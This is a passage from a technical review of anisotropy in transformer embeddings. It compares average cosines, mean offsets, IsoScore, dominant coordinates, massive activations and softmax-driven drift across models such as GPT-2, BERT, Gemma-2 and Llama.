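High average cosines also occur in models other than BERT and GPT-2, including speech and image models. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the average cosine at every layer of a wide range of models. They used Wikipedia articles for the text models, recorded speech for the speech models and photographs for the image models.

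All the text models that build their representations from characters or bytes had a high average cosine similarity in at least one layer. In the three speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper), the average was at least 0.2 in every layer. This is far above chance, since the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.036. Image transformers varied more, with averages close to zero in MiT and low in every layer of ViT. Most of the convolutional networks, which don't need attention, were also close to zero, except ResNet-50, whose average fell with depth.

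Godey and colleagues then tested whether the average cosine follows the length of the average vector, ‖m‖. For each model, they computed the Spearman correlation between the two across layers, which is high when the layers with the longest average vectors also have the highest average cosines. The correlation was statistically significant for most of the text models, including BERT and RoBERTa. It was not significant for GPT-2, two character- or byte-based text models (CANINE-c and MANTa-base), two speech models (HuBERT and Whisper-base) and most of the convolutional networks. They conclude that anisotropy is not always correlated with a drift of the embeddings away from the origin.

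The correlation can fail because ‖m‖ depends on how long the embeddings are, while the average cosine does not. Even in the exceptions, a high average cosine requires a mean offset once every vector is scaled to length 1. In GPT-2, the average cosine is roughly constant from layer 2 to layer 8. Over the same layers, the length of the average type vector grows from 39.5 to 67.0, according to Adler and colleagues, mostly because all the embeddings get longer.

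The test also has little data. GPT-2 gives 13 pairs of numbers, one for each layer and one for the input, so a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level. A deeper model gives more pairs, so a weaker correlation can be significant. Godey and colleagues say that the test may not suit such noisy data, and for GPT-2 the Pearson correlation, which measures linear relationships, gave a noticeably different p-value. Dividing ‖m‖ by the average length of the embeddings would remove the effect of scale, but the result would match the average cosine almost by definition.

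### Average type vectors in GPT-2 and Gemma-2

Adler and colleagues published numbers for every layer of GPT-2 and of Gemma-2-2B, a newer Google model with about two billion parameters. They ran both models on a large collection of web pages and computed the average residual-stream vector for each of the 1,000 most frequent token types. They then took the unweighted mean of these 1,000 vectors and measured how far the vectors lie from it on average. The table shows selected layers, with layer 0 as the input. The last column is calculated from their figures.

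| Model | Layer | Length of the average type vector | Mean distance of types from it | Distance ÷ length | Mean share is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 99.1 | 67.9 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
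| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 49.9 | 55.3 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | 64.7 | 56.8 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14 | 114.5 | 72.3 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The last column uses the square of the mean distance as the total variance. This underestimates the variance because the mean of the squared distances is at least as large as the square of the mean distance, and because the figures leave out V_W, the variation between occurrences of the same type. The true mean share, computed with the same 1,000 types and equal weights, can therefore only be lower than the value in the column.

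In GPT-2, the length of the average type vector grows from about 35 at layer 1 to 379 at layer 12. The distance of the type vectors from this average also grows, but more slowly, so the ratio of distance to length falls from about 0.8 to 0.3. This matches what Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found in GPT-2. Most of the relative change comes in the last three layers, where Ethayarajh also saw the average cosine climb towards 1.

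In Gemma-2, the average type vector also grows in length, from about 25 to 424, but at the input the types are three times as far from their average as the average is from the origin. This ratio falls quickly through the first half of the model, reaches 0.63 at layer 14 and then stays between 0.61 and 0.75, without a surge at the end. For about the first six layers, the types even move closer to their average in absolute terms while the average vector gets longer.

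These figures cover only common tokens. The 1,000 types make up about two thirds of the tokens in the text. Rarer types could differ, since they had longer average vectors in Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's models.

### Causal and bidirectional attention

GPT-2 and Gemma-2 are causal models, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. BERT is bidirectional, so its vectors also depend on later tokens. In *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, Bihani and Rayz (2021) compared four 12-layer, 768-dimensional models and found much higher average cosines in GPT-2 and XLNet than in BERT and ELECTRA. They attribute the difference to GPT-2 and XLNet learning from context in one direction.

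The comparison doesn't isolate the direction of attention, because the four models also differ in their training objectives, and GPT-2 differs from BERT in where it applies layer normalization. XLNet is also not a clear example of a one-directional model, since it learns to predict words in many different orders and so uses context on both sides during training. ELECTRA's low average is partly misleading, because Bihani and Rayz found that its embeddings form dense groups that are far apart, so most random pairs combine vectors from different groups.

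*Learning to Look at the Other Side* describes a more direct test, comparing Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a small causal model, with a version that has bidirectional attention and some extra training to use it. The bidirectional version had a higher average cosine at every layer, the opposite of what the authors expected. These measurements show a decrease in isotropy, although the paper's conclusion says that bidirectional attention increased it. The extra training could be partly responsible, so the result doesn't prove that bidirectional attention raises the average cosine, but it does make it unlikely that causal attention alone explains the high values in causal models.

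The paper also found a large effect from further training with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts different ones. Training without labelled pairs gave the lowest average cosines of all the Llama versions, and training with labelled pairs gave the highest, even though the architecture and attention were the same.

Other comparisons also conflict. Godey and colleagues found extremely high averages in the decoders of T5 and ByT5, the parts of these models that generate text from left to right. But among the three code models Diera and colleagues measured, StarEncoder, the only one that is not a decoder, had the highest values. They averaged over each program's tokens, which removes much of the variation between tokens, so this result may not hold for single tokens.

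### Recent model families

Holmström and colleagues plotted the average cosine by layer for five families of causal models: BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and XGLM. In every family except XGLM, the average rises quickly after the input, stays high for most of the model and drops sharply in the last two layers. It reaches 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. XGLM is less regular. In XGLM-4.5B, the average falls to 0.57 partway through, which doesn't happen in the smaller XGLM models.

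Not all recent models have values this high, and the values depend on which vectors are averaged. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared only the last-token vectors of different prompts. The average cosine was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, and it hardly changed from layer to layer (the paper left out the last layer). The paper cites earlier work in which the average cosine rose with depth in Llama. It attributes the difference to the choice of pairs, because the earlier work compared tokens within a single prompt, which influence one another through attention at every layer.

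The shape of the cloud can change even when the average cosine stays flat. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) measured IsoScore, which ignores the mean, on the vectors of the last prompt token as five models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families answered multiple-choice questions. IsoScore rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle or later, and then dropped suddenly from one layer to the next. In Qwen3-8B, the drop came between layers 23 and 24, where the vectors also separated into groups by answer. On one benchmark, decoding the answer directly from the vectors was right 33% of the time before the drop and 96% after it. Such a change redistributes the variance among directions and need not affect M or the total V.

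### Agreement up to the middle, disagreement at the end

For token embeddings, these studies agree fairly well about the first half of a model. The average vector accounts for little of the squared length at the input, or at least for less than it does later, and its share grows over the early layers. They disagree about the last few layers, as the average cosines show:

| Models | Up to the middle layers | Last layers |
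|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Ethayarajh) | about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 | climbs to nearly 1 |
| BERT (Ethayarajh) | tends to rise | peaks at layer 11, much lower at layer 12 |
| BERT (Bihani and Rayz) | rises | keeps rising |
| Llama (*Learning to Look at the Other Side*) | jumps at layer 2, falls, then steady | rises, except after contrastive training without labels |
| BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, SmolLM3 (Holmström and colleagues) | rises quickly, then a long plateau | drops sharply in the last two layers |

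Some of this disagreement may come from the final normalization, which only some software applies to the last set of vectors it returns. Normalization can lower the average cosine considerably if its learned factors γ are small in the few coordinates that account for most of the average vector's length.

The final normalization can't explain everything, however. Holmström and colleagues describe a drop over two layers, and the normalization affects only the last. GPT-2's rise also starts too early, since the ratio of distance to length in the figures from Adler and colleagues already falls from 0.69 to 0.47 between layers 10 and 11. BERT normalizes every layer's output in the same way, so the two accounts of its last layer must differ for another reason, such as the text or the model version. Researchers comparing models should therefore avoid relying on the last layer alone, or should report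 it both with and without the final normalization.

### A long average vector in GPT-OSS-120B

In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) reports that the average vector of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has length 21.99, compared with 2.18 for the small model SmolLM2-135M and 0.35 or less for four others. He describes this as about 60 times more anisotropy than the next model, excluding SmolLM2, but the figure turns out to concern something else.

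The measurement covers the input embedding table, which stores one vector per vocabulary entry and contains no contextual embeddings. The average vector's length of 21.99 does not imply a large mean offset relative to the spread, because the average cosine in the same table is only 0.05. SmolLM2 has an average cosine of 0.45, although its average vector is only a tenth as long.

The likely reason is that the vectors are much longer in GPT-OSS-120B. If length and direction are unrelated, the average cosine is close to M/L², where L is the average length. L is then about 98 for GPT-OSS-120B (21.99/√0.05) and about 3.2 for SmolLM2 (2.18/√0.45). On this estimate, the average vector accounts for at most about 5% of the average squared length in the GPT-OSS-120B table, and ranking the models by anisotropy gives the reverse of ranking them by raw length.

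### The missing decomposition for large models

Of the work covered here, only Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measure M, V_W and V_B separately, and their largest model has 355 million parameters. They list the lack of larger models as a limitation and note that model size affects anisotropy. Their finding that V_W/V rises with depth comes from short inputs and three model families from 2018 and 2019.

For larger models, the studies above report average cosines or, for Gemma-2-2B, the positions of the token-type averages. Neither shows how much of the spread comes from context. Two models could have the same average cosine even if one has a tight cluster for each token type and the other has types that overlap almost entirely.

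The storage requirements are manageable. Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 token types and 2,304 dimensions, so storing an average vector for every type takes about 2.4 gigabytes per layer at four bytes per number, or 64 gigabytes for all 27 sets of vectors. Adler and colleagues already computed these averages for 1,000 types. To obtain V_W for the same types, they would have needed to store only one more number per type and layer, the mean squared norm.

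## What the mean and total variance do not show

Two sets of embeddings can have the same M and V but very different shapes. Suppose both sets are in 100 dimensions and have a mean vector 10 units long, so M = 100. The first set is a ball with a variance of 1 in every direction, so V = 100. The second set varies only in one direction, perpendicular to the mean vector. Half of its embeddings lie 10 units to one side of the mean and half lie 10 units to the other, so its V is also 100.

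In both cases, Q is 200, the mean share is 0.5, and the average cosine is about 0.50. But the embeddings in the ball vary in 100 independent directions, while those in the second cloud take only two values. V is the sum of the variances in each direction, so it does not depend on how evenly the variance is spread across them.

### Counting the directions that the variance fills

Every cloud has a set of perpendicular axes along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of the covariance matrix, with λ₁ the largest, and they add up to V. Rudman and colleagues define isotropy as equality among these d variances, so their IsoScore compares the list of eigenvalues with a list of d ones. It takes four steps:

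1. Multiply the eigenvalues by a constant that makes the sum of their squares equal to d, as it is for the list of ones.
2. Compute the distance between the two lists and divide it by √(2(d − √d)), the largest distance possible. The result, δ, is 0 for a ball and 1 for a line.
3. Compute φ = (d − δ²(d − √d))²/d², an estimate of the fraction of dimensions in use.
4. Since φ cannot be less than 1/d, stretch it to run from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (dφ − 1)/(d − 1).

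The steps reduce to a short formula. Let

k = V²/Σ λ_i²

Step 1 turns each eigenvalue into √d λ_i/√(Σ λ_i²), and these new values add up to √(dk). Their squared distance from the list of ones is therefore d − 2√(dk) + d, and dividing by 2(d − √d) gives

δ² = (d − √(dk))/(d − √d)

In step 3, the expression in brackets becomes d − (d − √(dk)) = √(dk), so φ = dk/d² = k/d. Step 4 then gives

IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1)

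Rudman and colleagues state the result as (k − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of dimensions, for clouds with equal variance in k directions and none in the others. The same formula holds for every cloud if k is defined as V²/Σ λ_i².

k is an effective number of dimensions. It is 100²/100 = 100 for the ball and 100²/100² = 1 for the second cloud, so their IsoScores are 1 and 0. Nobody needs to compute the eigenvalues to obtain it, because Σ λ_i² equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the covariance matrix.

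Rudman and colleagues set six requirements for a measure of isotropy. The measure should not change when the cloud of embeddings moves, rotates, or is scaled equally in every direction. It should fall towards zero as the variance in one direction outgrows the rest, rise linearly with the number of directions in use, and reflect the whole cloud rather than a small part of it. Of the five scores they tested on artificial data, only IsoScore met all six requirements, and the average cosine met only the one about rotation.

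Several of these results follow from the formula, since k depends only on the covariance matrix and any common factor cancels. The test of whether a score reflects the whole cloud is less clear-cut. It mixes points from a three-dimensional ball with points from a line, and a good score should be 0.5 when there are equally many of each. But IsoScore depends on the length of the line as well as the number of points on it. If the ball has a variance of 1 in each direction and the line passes through its centre with a variance of 3, the equal mixture has variances of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so k is 2 and IsoScore is 0.5. If the variance along the line is 1 instead, IsoScore is 0.83.

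On Wikipedia text, IsoScore was below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), so k was below 140 in a space of 768 dimensions. IsoScore did not decrease significantly with depth. Because k is never less than 1, Rudman and colleagues' statement that GPT and GPT-2 do not use a single dimension evenly cannot be literally true.

They found much lower average cosines than earlier studies did, and they suggest that the earlier studies sampled too few pairs. That explanation is unlikely, because the average of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03. A large difference must have another cause, such as the text or the choice of vectors.

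Sample size matters far more for k. If n embeddings come from a normal distribution, then approximately

1/(measured k) = 1/(true k) + 1/n

With 1,000 embeddings from a perfectly round cloud in 768 dimensions, the measured k would be about 434. With 250,000 it would be 766.

### Whether the mean should count

Rudman and colleagues are right to ignore the mean when the question is how much of the space a model's embeddings use. Shifting all the embeddings by the same vector does not change how they differ from one another, so a measure that centring can bring to its ideal value is the wrong one for this question.

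An offset from the origin is a real property of the embeddings, and it affects any calculation that uses dot products or cosines. Suppose a search system scores documents by their dot product with a query. The query is (0, 1) and the two documents are (0, 1) and (1, 0.5), so the first document wins by 1 to 0.5. Moving all three vectors 10 units along the first axis changes the scores to 101 and 110.5, and the second document wins. Whatever the query, the offset adds more to the scores of documents that lie further along its direction. Bernas and colleagues list retrieval, among other uses, when they explain why researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect.

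A language model's predictions also depend on the origin. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the final embedding with a learned vector w for that token. Adding a constant vector c to the embedding changes each score by c·w, which differs between tokens, so the predictions change.

Many models also normalize their vectors with RMSNorm, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write (leaving out its learned factors) as

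RMSNorm(h) = √d h/‖h‖

Length normalization divides each vector by its distance from the origin. It spreads a ball of points centred on the origin over the whole unit sphere, but it maps the same ball to a small patch of the sphere if the ball is far from the origin. The two balls have the same covariance matrix before normalization and very different ones after it.

A covariance-only definition is useful because it keeps the offset and the shape apart, but it does not make the offset irrelevant.

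### Coordinates that dominate the cosine

M does not show how the squared length of the average vector is divided among its coordinates. In 100 dimensions, the vectors (10, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, …, 1) both have a squared length of 100.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this division. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term, u_i v_i/(‖u‖ ‖v‖), for each coordinate, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of the average cosine that comes from the largest term and from the three largest together. Each transformer's vectors have 768 coordinates, and the static vectors have 300.

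| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest coordinate | Three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

The same shares can be computed from the average vector m. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the average of u_i v_i over all ordered pairs is m_i², the square of the average vector's coordinate i. Coordinate i therefore contributes the fraction m_i²/M, and a researcher who already has m can calculate it without going through the pairs.

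In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has an average value of 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, while the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 460.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the average embedding vector lines up with a few of the model's own axes. This matters because the learned factors in layer normalization act on each coordinate separately, but it does not make the average vector any shorter. Any average vector points in a single direction, and rotating the axes can put its whole length into one coordinate or spread it evenly over all of them. Their conclusion that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates, not a global property of the space, therefore goes too far.

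Their second experiment has a more serious consequence for anyone who uses cosines. A coordinate with a large, constant value would raise every cosine and shrink the differences between them, but would barely change which pairs are most similar. To test whether the largest coordinates behaved this way, they removed them and compared the new cosines with the old ones. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original cosines in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8% in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% with one coordinate removed but only 23% with three removed. For word2vec, it was still above 99% with three removed.

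The dominant coordinates also determine which tokens look similar, but they matter much less to the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Removing the dominant coordinates from GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no effect. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. In these models, a large offset distorts similarity measurements more than it affects the output.

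The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens at the first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

### Round clusters in an elongated cloud

A cloud can be long because it consists of separate round clusters. Suppose the 100-dimensional embeddings form two balls, each with a variance of 0.5 in every direction, and the centres lie about 7.07 units on either side of the overall average. The variance is 50 within the balls and 50 between them, so V is again 100. The variance is 50.5 along the line joining the centres and 0.5 in each other direction. This gives k = 3.9 and an IsoScore of 0.03, although each ball on its own has an IsoScore of 1.

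In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in contextual embeddings. They argue that isotropy exists within the space even though most of the vectors fall in a narrow cone.

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, found that grouping embeddings into clusters and centring each one made the spaces of BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic, by their description, but not that of GPT-2. They used a score that is close to 1 for isotropic embeddings. With 20 clusters, it rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 for BERT and from 0.000003 to 0.60 for RoBERTa, but only reached about 10⁻⁴⁷ for GPT-2. They suggest that Cai and colleagues reached a different conclusion about GPT-2 because Cai's group used cosines. GPT-2's centred clusters lie along a line,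 which makes the average cosine nearly zero even though the embeddings are far from isotropic.

The gap between the models is hard to interpret because the score depends on scale. For each direction u, exp(u·x) is summed over the embeddings x, and the score is the smallest sum divided by the largest. For a centred normal distribution, multiplying every embedding by 10 raises the score to the power of 100, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.00003 even though the distribution's shape hasn't changed. GPT-2's tiny values may therefore reflect long vectors as well as an uneven spread across directions.

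Clustering can also produce isotropic groups from data that has no natural clusters. K-means favors compact groups, so it tends to cut a long cloud across its length. A uniform rod with a variance of 100 along its length and 1 across it has no clusters, but cutting it into ten equal pieces leaves each piece with a variance of 1 in both directions. Greater isotropy after clustering is therefore weak evidence for natural clusters. The contents of the groups are better evidence. Rajaee and Pilehvar found groups dominated by punctuation and function words, and also found that verbs separate by tense. In BERT, two uses of a verb in the same tense but with different meanings were 14.2 units apart on average, while two uses with the same meaning in different tenses were 14.9 apart.

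An embedding space as a whole can be isotropic and still contain clusters. For example, four tight clusters at the corners of a square have the same variance in both directions, so their IsoScore is 1. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that strict isotropy, as IsoScore measures it, requires the absence of clusters and so conflicts with the aims of linear classifiers, which is too strong as a general rule. The conflict is real when there are few clusters and many dimensions, because nearly all the variance of c very tight clusters lies in at most c − 1 directions. A classifier that pulls its examples into two tight groups in 768 dimensions will push k towards 1.

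If embeddings are already isotropic where it matters, forcing the whole space to be isotropic should bring little benefit. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) tested three methods for doing this and found no consistent gains. On English-to-Romanian translation, the most aggressive method raised an isotropy score from 0.88 to 1.00 but lowered translation quality from 26.2 to 22.9 BLEU. This is a reason not to treat isotropy as a goal. However, that method and its score apply to the model's output vectors, one per vocabulary entry, so the result provides little evidence about clusters of contextual embeddings.

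### A first token that outweighs the rest of the text

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few positions, usually the first token. They can make one vector so long that it largely determines every statistic based on squared lengths.

Consider a text of 100 tokens. Ninety-nine of them have a squared length of 100 and a mean share of 0.6, so their average vector has a squared length of 60. The first token has a length of 1,000 and is at right angles to all the others. Including it gives

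M = (99² × 60 + 1,000²)/100² = 158.8

Q = (99 × 100 + 1,000²)/100 = 10,099

| | 99 ordinary tokens | All 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V | 40 | 9,940 |
| M/Q | 0.60 | 0.016 |
| Average cosine | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Top-component share (p1), not centred | at least 0.60 | 0.990 |
| Top-component share (p1), centred | depends on their shape | 0.996 |
| k | depends on their shape | 1.01 |

In a set of 100 embeddings, a single outlier at the first token cuts the mean share from 0.6 to 0.016 and raises p1 to 0.99, even though the other 99 embeddings have not moved. The first change could be mistaken for the disappearance of a mean offset, and the second for extreme anisotropy. The average cosine hardly changes because it gives every vector the same weight. Centring the embeddings does not remove the outlier's effect, because the first token remains far from the new origin.

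The size of the effect depends on the length of the text. With the same vectors, the mean share M/Q would be 0.055 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.30 in one of 10,000, so two researchers who measure the same model on texts of different lengths could report very different values.

Averaging over many texts does not remove the problem, because the long vector is nearly the same in each. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared inputs from different tasks in Qwen3-4B and found that once the massive activation appeared, the first token's vector kept almost the same length and direction across inputs and through the following layers. Qwen3-4B has no special token to mark the start of a text, so the model produces this vector from whatever word comes first.

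#### A lower bound on the top-component share

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the first token's vector is long enough, it must dominate the singular values. Let A be the squared length of that vector (written M in the paper, but not the squared mean norm), B the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and θ_i the angle between token i and the first token.

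The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the highest total of squared projections (u·x_i)² that any unit vector u can achieve. Choose u to point along the first token. That token then contributes A, and each of the others contributes ‖x_i‖² cos²θ_i. If α is the average of cos²θ_i over the other tokens, weighted by squared length, then

σ₁² ≥ A + αB

p1 ≥ (A + αB)/(A + B)

In the example, A is 1,000,000, B is 9,900 and α is 0, so p1 is at least 0.990. The bound approaches 1 if the first token's vector becomes very long or the other vectors align with it.

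Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the length of the first token's vector and the entropy of the squared singular values, which is low when a few of those values are much larger than the rest. They used about 7,500 school mathematics problems and six models, from Pythia 410M to LLaMA3 8B. In the layers where the first token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, the entropy fell sharply. Changes in the two quantities from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9. The pattern also appeared in LLaMA3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT-OSS-120B, although the researchers tested these larger models on only one problem.

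To test the cause, researchers stopped the feed-forward part of LLaMA3 8B's first layer from adding anything to the first token. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The intervention also removed the model's attention sinks, tokens that attract most of the attention regardless of their meaning.

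Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as compression of information in the middle layers. The theorem and the ablation do not establish this for the ordinary tokens, because the matrix includes the first token, and shortening its row lowers p1 however the other rows are arranged. Computing the entropy without the first token would be a more direct test.

#### Where the long vector comes from and where it goes

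Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (attention or feed-forward parts) add extreme values to the residual stream, and one or more late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 adds the extreme values and block 62 cancels them. The blocks in between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the extreme values persist.

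The spikes usually come from a feed-forward block. For a normalized input h, the block's output in an affected coordinate is roughly λ(s·h)², where s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. Because of the square, an input half as well aligned with s produces a quarter of the output, so few tokens cause a spike. The affected coordinates have nearly the same s, so they spike together.

The number of layers that make the first token's vector longer than the others varies by model. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to a single layer, but Sun and colleagues found two such layers in Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to intervene in several layers of Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B to remove it. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with long vectors, and the model shortens every vector except the first.

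A language model can work without these extreme values. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalization, with no loss in language-modelling performance.

### Why some studies find a peak in the middle layers

The earlier proof that a token type's uncentred p1 is never below its mean share holds for any set of embeddings. There is an upper limit too, because no direction can have more than M from the average vector and λ₁ from the variance:

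M/Q ≤ p1 (not centred) ≤ (M + λ₁)/Q

An uncentred p1 can therefore be large because of a mean offset, because of unequal variance, or because of both. The centred version is λ₁/V, which depends only on the variance. The three 100-dimensional clouds show how much the choice matters:

| | One ball | Two points | Two balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| M/Q | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p1, not centred | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
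| p1, centred | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
| k | 100 | 1 | 3.9 |

Studies of how anisotropy changes with depth have used different rows of this table. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the mean share generally rises towards the last layers. *The Shape of Learning* instead defines anisotropy as p1 of the centred matrix. It found that p1 peaks in the middle layers of models that generate text, such as GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, and is much more even across the layers of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which read text in both directions. These results are compatible because a mean offset can keep growing while the variance becomes less concentrated.

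Massive activations probably cause the peak. They appear in early layers and vanish near the end, and in between they can push p1 close to 1 with or without centring. This would also explain why the curves are flatter in BERT and RoBERTa, where normalization after every layer prevents one token's vector from becoming hundreds of times longer than the rest. The timing during training also fits. *The Shape of Learning* reports that centred p1 grows and then levels off in Pythia-2.8B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw massive activations emerge in other Pythia models after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

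The explanation is an inference, because *The Shape of Learning* gives no results without the first tokens. It also cannot account for the long plateau in the average cosine that Holmström and colleagues found in the middle layers, since a single token per text would barely affect that average. A study that included first tokens and measured M/Q could find a trough in the layers where p1 peaks.

### Numbers to report together

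For each layer, a short set of numbers covers most of these cases:

- M/Q, for the mean offset
- V_W/V, for the part of the variance that lies within token types
- k, together with the number of dimensions and embeddings, for unequal variance
- the largest share of M, and of V, that comes from a single coordinate
- the first position's share of the total squared length

M/Q and k should appear twice, once for all tokens and once without the first position. If the two versions differ greatly, the all-token values mostly describe one vector, and the values without the first position describe the ordinary tokens. A centred p1 adds little when k is known, since it must lie between 1/k and 1/√k. Clusters need a separate check, such as computing k within the most frequent token types.

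Only k requires much more storage than the one-pass method already uses, because computing it requires the whole covariance matrix. In 64-bit numbers, the matrix takes up about 5 megabytes per layer for 768 dimensions and 134 megabytes for 4,096.

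## Why the average vector is large

A mean offset could start in a model's stored tables of vectors or in the contextual embeddings it computes for each text. The input table supplies the starting embeddings, and the output table holds the vectors used to score each possible next token. Something that shifts a table does not necessarily shift the contextual embeddings, or vice versa. The two shifts are harder to separate in models with weight tying, such as GPT-2, which use the same table for input and output.

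### Rare tokens and the softmax

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a transformer to translate English into German and found that nearly all pairs of vectors in its tied table had a positive cosine. They traced this to the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. With h as the final contextual embedding and w_i as the output vector of token i, the probability of token i is

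p_i = exp(w_i·h) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h)

Training lowers −log p_t, where t is the token that actually comes next. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the output vectors as follows:

w_t moves by +η(1 − p_t)h

every other w_i moves by −η p_i h

The correct token's vector moves towards h, and all the others move away from it. Even a common word's vector usually moves away, since "is" makes up only about 1% of the translation data. A rare word is almost never the correct token, so training pushes its vector away from nearly every h. If the h vectors share a direction, the pushes also share one. In *Too Much in Common* (2021), Biś, Podkorytov and Liu named this the common enemy effect and found that the word vectors are nearly isotropic around their average.

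Gao and colleagues first analysed a word that never occurs in the training data, keeping all other parameters fixed. They call v a uniformly negative direction if v·h is negative for every context embedding h in the training data. Moving the unseen word's vector along v lowers the word's score in every context and so always reduces the loss, which means the best vector is infinitely long. They proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the context embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them, does not include the origin.

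The four example vectors (4, 1), (4, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1) meet this condition. The direction (−1, 0) has dot products of −4, −4, −2 and −2 with them, and (−1, s) also works for any s between −2 and 2. After centring, the four vectors surround the origin and no direction works. The theorem explains how one-sided contextual embeddings shift the output table, but not why the contextual embeddings are one-sided.

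Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalization makes the condition hold almost always. The elements of a normalized vector z sum to zero before the model applies γ and β. If h = γz + β, dividing each element of h by its γ_i and adding up the results gives the same number for every token:

Σ h_i/γ_i = Σ z_i + Σ β_i/γ_i = Σ β_i/γ_i

Unless this number is zero, all the embeddings lie on a flat surface that does not pass through the origin, and one of the two directions perpendicular to that surface is uniformly negative.

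This argument is correct, but the surface may pass very close to the origin. In 768 dimensions, with every γ_i equal to 1 and every β_i equal to 0.01, it passes 0.28 units from the origin, while the embeddings are about 27.7 units long. The condition then guarantees a mean share of only 0.0001, and any drift it caused would be slow. The argument also does not cover models with RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean of the elements and usually has no β.

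For words that are rare but do occur, a further theorem bounds how far the best vector can lie from that of an unseen word. If ε is the share of sentences that contain the word, the squared distance is at most

4εB/(a − ε(a + b))

Here B limits the size of the loss on sentences with the word, b limits how strongly that loss can curve downwards, and a is the minimum upward curvature of the loss on all other sentences. When ε is small, halving a word's frequency roughly halves the bound. Nearly all the sentences that lack one rare word also lack any other given rare word, so the two words' vectors should end up close together. The bound requires a to be positive, which rules out the case where the best vector is infinitely long. To meet this condition in practice, training would need some penalty on long vectors.

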